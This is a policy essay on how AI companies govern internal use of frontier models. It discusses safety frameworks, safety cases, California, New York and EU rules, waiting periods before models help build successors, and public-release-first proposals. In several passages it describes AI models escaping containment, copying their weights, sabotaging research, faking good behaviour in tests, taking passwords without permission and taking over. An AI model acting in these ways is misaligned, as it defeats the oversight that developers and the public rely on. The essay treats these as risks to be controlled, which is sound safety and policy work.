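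Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* comes closest to requiring a safety argument before internal use. Version 3, from September 2025, extended the company's reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models that reach its thresholds for automating AI research. Staff prepare a case that the risks are acceptable, and a governance body must find it adequate. The requirement is narrow, because it starts only at those thresholds and a small deployment can come first, but it covers the use that has the lightest treatment in OpenAI's table.

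*All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, quotes Google DeepMind's rule that when a model reaches an alert threshold, bodies "such as" its AGI Safety Council review and approve the response. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear whether any of these bodies could halt a deployment without senior executives' agreement. In version 3.1 of its safety framework, which it cited to the institute in 2026, the company also says it "aims to" share information with governments if a model poses a material, unmitigated danger to the public. The phrases "such as" and "aims to" commit the company to little.

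The institute's reviewers welcomed the loss-of-control provisions and more detailed threat descriptions in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the second version of its policy, but wanted measurable thresholds and a way to audit compliance. They were more critical of xAI, finding no procedure that linked a dangerous test result to a deployment decision. Without such a link, a threshold cannot establish either learning-first or precaution-first sequencing, because crossing it does not trigger any action.

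### What the companies told the survey

In its survey, the institute asks companies whether outside organisations finished testing a model before or after "broad" internal deployment, in which many teams can use the model for normal work. Access for teams building or testing the model does not count.

OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai, Anthropic and Google DeepMind answered a survey that accompanied the winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). OpenAI said that outside tests came after broad internal use. Another company said they came before it. A third had finished only the outside tests of hacking, scheming and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether it is being tested). The other two left the question blank.

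In the July 2026 edition, OpenAI again answered "after", and one other company answered "before". The institute advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad use. The answers are self-reported, and the question excludes tests by a company's own staff, so a company that answered "after" may already have tested the model itself.

Another survey answer suggests how much internal use companies would lose by completing outside tests before broad internal use. Asked how long any outside evaluator had continuous access before a release, both companies that answered chose "more than two weeks". If they had kept the model from most staff during that time, they would have lost a few weeks of broad use but could have continued a small pilot. Outside tests would also have to begin earlier, on a less finished model, and evaluators might need to repeat some of them on the final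 one.

In 2025, OpenAI explained its rules by pointing to the Critical threshold, which it said none of its models had reached. By 2026, it was worried about the High threshold. It wrote that a model good at hacking could remove an obstacle to some of the dangers of internal use. If such a model could also work alone for long periods, it might plausibly succeed in copying itself elsewhere or sabotaging research if it tended to try. OpenAI had therefore described much of the hazard before July, and had said that this made it important to improve its internal safeguards "ahead of more capable systems".

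xAI was blunter. In the July 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute recorded that xAI had no formal risk management requirements for internal deployment, although it logged all internal use and kept the logs for at least 30 days. Zhipu AI, the Chinese company now known as Z.ai, did have formal requirements, less strict than those for outside release. It also reported live monitoring and review of all internal interactions. xAI's arrangement was learning-first at best, and only if somebody read the logs.

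### Safety cases

Thresholds do not ensure adequate safeguards when a company misjudges a model or has not specified what safeguards the model needs. OpenAI's September guidelines on safety cases address this by applying to every frontier reinforcement learning run, whatever level the model has reached.

A safety case sets out a claim, the reasoning for it and the evidence. For a training run, the main claim might be that the model cannot cause serious harm outside the company. Supporting claims might be that it can't reach the internet and that staff would stop it quickly if it did. To test the first, other agents could spend a week trying to break out. To test the second, engineers could stage an escape and time the shutdown. The safety case should also list what would disprove its claims, such as a service with an outside connection that nobody had listed.

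Before the September escape, OpenAI could have recorded on a checklist that it had an automatic shutdown, but a safety case would have required reasons to believe the shutdown worked. A safety case can also fail for operational reasons, for example if nobody would answer an alert at three in the morning.

Other industries have learned that a safety case can become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Engineers had completed its safety case the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the safety case had missed the dangers that led to the fire, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with a long flying record was safe anyway.

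An AI company could make the same mistake with a model that has behaved well for months. It could guard against this by paying a separate team to look for flaws in the safety case and letting that team delay the run. Even an incomplete safety case may be useful if it lists what the company does not know, because managers can then keep the run small until someone answers those questions.

### California's SB 53

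California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to large frontier developers, which are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations. Each must publish a safety framework and follow it.

The law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so the public report on a new model is due at release. Two other provisions deal with internal use. The framework must explain how the company manages catastrophic risks from using its own models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also explain how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". The second provision is the closest the law comes to requiring a check before internal use,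 but the company designs the check and decides whether the model has passed.

California's law is worded more broadly than OpenAI's document. The law gives a model evading oversight as one example of a risk from internal use, while OpenAI's document covers internal models only for that risk, and only in some cases. An employee's use of an internal model to plan an attack would fit the law's general wording more easily than OpenAI's summary of its scope.

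Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. If a company reports every 13 weeks and a six-week period of internal use before public announcement, like that of Mythos Preview, begins at a random time, there is about a 54% chance that the state will receive no scheduled summary during that period.

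The state also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Deception counts if a model uses it to defeat its developer's controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke that behaviour. Nobody was hurt in the attack on Hugging Face, so a duty to report it would probably have depended on the deception clause. Lawyers could dispute whether a hacking test is designed to provoke an escape from the test, and so whether the exception applies.

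Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, which go up to $1 million for each violation. That maximum equals the cost of one day's delay in the earlier waiting calculation. The law probably influences companies more through what it makes them write down than through fines. The state can enforce a published promise, and a whistleblower or journalist can compare it with what the company did. But careful lawyers will prefer vague promises, and a company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

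### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned companies from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to California's law, and those amendments removed the ban. The act still covers risks from internal use, and it requires companies to report a safety incident within 72 hours. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will supervise them.

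The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Signatories agree to assess the most serious risks throughout a model's life and to develop, sell or use the model only if they find those risks acceptable. On paper this is the broadest precaution-first rule of the three, because it covers use and applies before any release. Each company still decides for itself whether the risks are acceptable, by criteria it has chosen.

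A signatory sends its model report to the EU's AI Office by the time it puts the model on the European market, or up to 15 business days later in some cases. The report describes how the company has used the model, including to develop or oversee other models. For a model that stays inside the company, that deadline may never arrive. The AI Act's introductory text also excludes models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. An agent that writes most of the code for a public chatbot seems fairly essential to a product, but no court has ruled on this.

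| Rules | Routine reports that cover internal use | Deadline for serious incidents |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to people |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Summaries modelled on California's | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | In the model report, by the time the model goes on the market | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

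The EU's shorter deadlines include five days to report a serious security breach, such as the theft of weights or a model copying its own weights elsewhere. A company could not delay such a report until its next quarterly summary.

Maheshwari and colleagues designed their guide to reporting on internal use so that one report could satisfy all three sets of rules. They consider two sources of danger, AI systems that misbehave on their own and insiders who abuse their access. The company reports on means, motive and opportunity for each. For an AI agent, means would include its hacking ability, motive would include any sign of misalignment, and opportunity would include the systems it can reach without supervision. A report on Mythos Preview that gave only behavioural test results would have covered motive but not means or opportunity.

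The guide would make reports easier to compare, but a report describes a decision the company has already made or is free to make. To make broad internal use depend on the report, a company could promise to finish it beforehand and let someone outside the model's team refuse permission.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three pending proposals in the US Congress that would let the government block dangerous models. One, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Another, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

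## Waiting periods and letting outsiders use a model first

The rules in force set no minimum time between finishing a new model and using it to develop its successor. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed one in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). A company that trained a significantly more capable model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later ones, and a government agency could make the wait much longer. Two days later, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested amending the proposal to give the public access to the model during the wait.

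### Fourteen days without capabilities research

Anthropic is voluntarily trying a shorter version. After training each model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for capabilities research (research aimed at making future models more capable). Reuters' *Anthropic to impose waiting period on AI self-improvement* (2026) reports that the company may lengthen the period over time.

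The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to improve the next generation of models. Amodei considers much of this ordinary, since companies have for years used models to write data-filtering code and speed up calculations on their chips. The danger is in the extreme case, where a model builds its successor, which builds the next, and no human takes part in the work or understands it. Amodei thinks AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon. Amodei's September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, had already argued that capabilities should advance more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up.

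The wait restricts what staff may use the model for, but not who may use it or what it can access. As Anthropic worded the pledge, lawyers, product engineers and safety researchers could all use a new model on the first day, so the wait is narrower than a gate before all internal use. A model that tends to take passwords without permission could still do so during the wait, while organizing the finance team's files. The 24-hour check on Claude Mythos Preview was far shorter, but it kept the model out of every agentic tool.

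Someone will also have to decide which work the waiting period covers. An engineer who makes a safety monitor cheaper to run may have found a way to make every model cheaper to run, including the ones in the next round of experiments. If the research team decides such cases itself, the waiting period will probably end up covering only the most obvious work.

The pledge bars one use of the model for a set period but doesn't require the model to pass a test. Even so, two weeks of ordinary use would probably reveal the more common failures before the model worked on its successor's code. The company would learn less about sabotage of AI research, because nobody would have asked the model to do that research.

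It also matters when the 14 days begin. If the period begins only when training ends, researchers might use earlier snapshots for weeks before it starts, unless Anthropic applies the rule to those too. If it begins with the first usable snapshot, a rule like this would have kept Mythos Preview, which staff received in late February, out of capabilities research until about the second week of March.

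### How much time a wait would gain

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, has estimated the effect with a computer model of how AI research might speed up as AI does more of it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, assumed that the 60-to-90-day wait began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement in a model, which Lifland calls generous. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same computer model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability.

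| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

Lifland's figures are medians with wide uncertainty. The two analyses agree fairly well, but they would be expected to, since they share a model.

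The total delay can exceed the length of one wait because the company waits again with each new model. But each wait sets research back by much less than its full length, because researchers keep using the previous model. Suppose the new model would make research go 20% faster than the old one. Work that takes 14 days with the old model would take about 11.7 days with the new one, so a 14-day wait would set research back by roughly 2.3 days. A 60-day wait would set it back by 10 days, or by 30 days if the new model would double the speed of research.

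The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) makes a rough estimate of the most that Anthropic's pledge could achieve in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He supposes six more generations of Claude before the company loses control, and deliberately assumes no progress at all during each wait. Six waits of 14 days make 84 days, which he finds hopelessly inadequate. He also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do too.

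Competition is a weaker excuse for skipping a waiting period when the new model is a small improvement than when it is a large one. Losing ten days per model is a small setback for a company that has just delayed a training run by six weeks. Losing thirty days would be a bigger setback, but a model that doubles the pace of research is also the one that most needs checking first.

Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain an extra year or two. Gould and Bostock conclude that these proposals would not gain that much, and their figures support that conclusion. The 60-day wait gains 2.1 days per day of waiting, and at that ratio a year's delay would need a wait of nearly six months. The AI Futures Project has discussed an even stricter rule, which would allow only models trained at least nine months ago to help with AI research.

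The value of a waiting period depends on what a company can do with the days gained, as well as how many there are. A flaw that testers find on the tenth day, before the model has written any of its successor's training code, is much easier to fix than the same flaw a month later. Lifland also sees some value in practising. A company that has never held a model back from its own researchers doesn't know which experiments will stall or who will ask for exemptions, and it can find out with little disruption by waiting 14 days.

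### The delay in pretraining

The same essay also announced that Anthropic was postponing pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that no particular incident prompted the delay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, explains that Anthropic wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Anthropic may extend the delay if it has not made enough progress by January.

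Lifland estimates that a six-week wait achieves less than three times as much as a 14-day wait. In the project's model, the median delay to dangerous capabilities is only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Research continues during the wait, so Anthropic can start the January run with whatever its staff have discovered since November.

The delay may do more for safety than one would expect from that figure. Nolan reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. Six weeks of their work could matter a good deal if it makes the new model's weights harder to steal. But the delay sets no conditions on how staff use the models Anthropic already has, so it does little to settle whether use or controls should come first.

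### A fixed time or a passed test

Some weeks before Amodei's essay, the blogger annawang (2026) set out a stricter waiting rule in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*. The rule would bar all internal use of a new snapshot, except safety testing, for a set number of days. The period would start when the developer gave an auditor the snapshot's hash, a short fingerprint of its exact weights. The developer then could not quietly test one version and deploy another, and nobody could dispute the starting date.

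The wait would begin at 10 days and might rise to 90, since problems involving long tasks, memory or large groups of agents take longer to appear. Training could continue during the wait, because stopping it would give developers a reason to save fewer snapshots for testing. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named snapshot early, for instance to counter another model already doing damage.

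A fixed waiting period is easy to enforce because nobody can dispute whether it has passed. It also removes most of the reason to rush the tests, since finishing early gains nothing. But if the rule only requires a 14-day wait, a model that does badly in tests on day three can still start work on day 15.

A test deals with that problem, but somebody has to decide what counts as passing, and the developer usually knows the most about the model and has the most to gain from a pass. Amodei would let the government block training or deployment when a model reaches a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei is also open to limits on the computing power used for AI research, but prefers the conditional approach because it rewards companies for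 making safer technology.

Lifland prefers the limits on computing power, which don't require anyone to certify that a particular model is safe. The science of risk assessment is so immature that contested judgements about individual models seem unavoidable to Lifland, and METR's doubts about Anthropic's August risk report support this worry. Even so, Lifland thinks the government should be able to block models, since the alternative is trusting companies to weigh the public's interest against their own.

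For internal use, a minimum time combined with a test is better than either alone, because managers can't cut the test short and the company has something specific to do during the wait. Fourteen days, which include only ten business days, looks too short for this. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes the EU's Code of Practice, which describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most serious risks and methods of evaluation. METR had access to GPT-5 for four weeks before its release in 2025 and spent three of them evaluating it. A 60-day wait would leave time for an evaluation of that length, a fix and a second test.

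### The case for outside use first

A longer wait would still leave the company's own staff as the main people who know how the model behaves. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post on the AI Futures Project's notes blog from the summer of 2026, argues that caution about public release may be making matters worse. The post is openly tentative. It concentrates on takeover, whether by a misaligned AI or by a small group of people using one, and describes the route in two steps:

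1. A company uses a new model internally to automate AI research, and the model develops a more capable successor.
2. The company releases the successor, which takes over if it is able to and wants to.

On this argument, the company should be most careful before it lets a model do AI research. The catastrophe happens in the second step, but testing the successor before release may come too late, because the model used in the first step has already shaped the successor's goals. A successor capable of taking over might also fake good behaviour in the tests or outmanoeuvre the people deciding whether to release it.

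Delaying a model's public release also concentrates power in the company that has it and leaves outsiders less time to understand what AI can do before the next advance. In *AI 2027*, the project's fictional scenario, the public's models are months behind those inside the leading company. Only that company and a few senior officials see the sudden acceleration in AI research, and nobody acts effectively. The post therefore recommends against delaying public release unless the company also slows development and internal use. It recommends that companies release models nearly able to automate AI research before using them for that research.

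Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes a rule that a model must be in public use for 90 days before it may help build its successor. The company could take as long as it needed to build safeguards before the release, and the public version could differ from the internal one. For example, Anthropic could use Mythos for its research if Fable, the version with more safeguards, had been available to the public. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, proposes a simpler rule with no waiting period, under which companies could use only publicly released models for internal research and development.

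Patel expects the gap between internal and public models to widen if nobody intervenes. To release a model, a company has to build filters against misuse, arrange secure hosting with cloud partners, deal with lawyers and train the model for jobs such as designing slides. None of that helps a company that mainly wants to build the next model. The leading firm may also expect to earn far more by reaching superintelligence first than by selling today's models. It may also fear that each impressive release will anger workers whose jobs it threatens.

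Faster progress widens the gap between a company's staff and the public even if the delay before release stays the same. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's November assessment of Anthropic put the pace of improvement at about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. At double the pace, a company that keeps a model internal for six weeks puts its staff as far ahead of the public as a 12-week delay would have before.

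### Misuse, theft and recall

AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, summarizes Patel's argument as taking the lower-stakes risk before the higher-stakes one. On this view, a company that doesn't trust a model with the public should trust it even less to build a successor. Patel goes further and says that the problems a company must solve before release are a subset of those it must solve before automated research.

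The subset claim is too strong. Much of the work before a release is meant to stop strangers from getting help with a biological weapon. A company could be bad at that and still be good at watching its own agents, whose users it has vetted. Patel replies that monitors too weak to notice help with a weapon would also miss sabotage in a data centre. Some weaknesses would cause both failures. But a filter that looks for dangerous biology in a conversation is a different tool from a monitor that follows an agent through a company's code, so one can work while the other fails.

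Whether public release is the lower-stakes risk also depends on the model. The AI Futures post considers the risk of catastrophic misuse quite low for models like Mythos Preview. It accepts that for the first models whose risk is not so low, delaying release probably reduces the danger in the short term. It finds the effect over one to five years less clear, because early public use also helps defenders prepare. It expects biological threats to be harder to defend against than cyberattacks, though developers can make a model refuse dangerous biology questions without hindering defenders much.

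A company can switch off a model it hosts, but it can't undo what people have already done with it. The model's answers may be the most valuable thing to leave the company, since rivals can use them to train their own models, a practice called distillation. Rivals can also use the model for their own research. The post calls this plausibly the biggest disadvantage of public release. The post and Patel both suggest that public models could refuse to help with frontier AI research, and Anthropic has begun trying to block such use.

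That remedy weakens the case for letting outsiders use the model first. If the public version refuses to do AI research, 90 days of public use will show very little about how the model behaves when asked to train another model, even if it shows a great deal about other work, such as writing tax software. The company would still need to test that behavior separately, on isolated copies of its systems.

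Theft is a smaller objection because, as METR pointed out, thieves can also steal the weights of an internal model. Customers of a hosted service never receive the weights, but serving millions of customers may put the weights on more machines, some belonging to cloud partners, and each additional site needs protecting. Publishing the weights would be a different matter, but Patel's rule doesn't require it.

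### Access for some outsiders

A company could give a new model to selected outsiders before its own researchers use it heavily. Suppose 1,000 academics and security specialists each ran five monitored sessions a day for 14 days. They would use the model for kinds of work that the company's staff never do, and their 70,000 sessions would probably reveal any failure that happens once in 10,000 sessions. The company would know who these outsiders were and could cut off anyone who misused the model.

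The AI Futures post doubts that this would be enough. It counts Anthropic's early offer of Mythos Preview to selected partners as limited access, and argues that such arrangements miss most of the benefits of full release, especially wide public awareness of what AI can do. That objection is fair if the aim is to prepare society. But a varied group of outsiders could supply most of what is needed to find faults before a model starts work on its successor, if they are allowed to try the model on AI research and publish what they find.

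Both conditions are difficult to meet. Companies will not want outsiders to see their research methods or publish much about them, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's November assessment showed. Unapproved people can also gain access even when the list of partners is short, as happened with Mythos Preview in April. Evaluators from METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture now work inside Anthropic with what Johnson describes as "employee-like access". They can examine research use that customers will never see, but there are too few of them to replace a large pilot.

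### The autumn of 2026

Anthropic's announcement on 30 November included a pause in public releases, which Eadicicco (2026) treated as the main news in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Some coverage did not distinguish between the company's measures, although they stop different things.

| Anthropic's measure | What it holds back | What can continue | When it ends |
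|---|---|---|---|
| Release pause | General release of new frontier models | Internal use | When Anthropic has improved its filters against misuse |
| Restricted internal deployment | Full internal use of one frontier model | Limited use and testing | Anthropic gave no date |
| Pretraining delay | The next model's main training run | Other research, and use of existing models | January at the earliest |
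| Waiting period | Capabilities research with each new frontier model | Other uses | 14 days after training |

Amodei explained that Anthropic's filters were not yet good enough for more capable models. The release pause he described applies to customers, but for one model the company also limited use by its own staff while it tested further and strengthened its monitoring and controls. This staff limit is closer to precaution-first than the 14-day trial is, because it covers every kind of work and depends on the state of the controls instead of a set number of days. But Amodei did not say how many people kept access, or what conditions would have to be met before the rest got it.

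It is unclear whether OpenAI's staff kept using GPT-6.1 Astra after the company held back its release that autumn. Under OpenAI's November rules, a model can fail its pre-release review and still be used inside the company. OpenAI had suspended tool use by its most capable models in September, but that suspension had ended on 1 October.

Brinton measured the gap between Anthropic's best internal and public models using a chart in METR's assessment. The chart scores models on a capability index and dates internal ones from when most employees could use them. From late February to late September, the best internal model led the best public one by about five points on average, or 5.4 after accounting for the period when Fable was rolled back. The figures stop before Anthropic's announcement, so they don't measure the effect of the release pause. The pause must directly widen the gap whenever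 staff start using a better model that customers can't have. The pretraining delay has the opposite effect, since it postpones the next internal model and gives the release teams time to catch up.

By the AI Futures post's standard, Anthropic did better this time than in the spring, when it kept Mythos Preview from the public but used it widely itself. This time it also slowed some development and some internal use. Patel's rule would have gone much further, because Anthropic could not have used any model caught by the release pause for capabilities research until the filters were ready and the public had used the model for 90 days. Its researchers would then have had equally strong reasons to help finish the filters and to declare them good enough.
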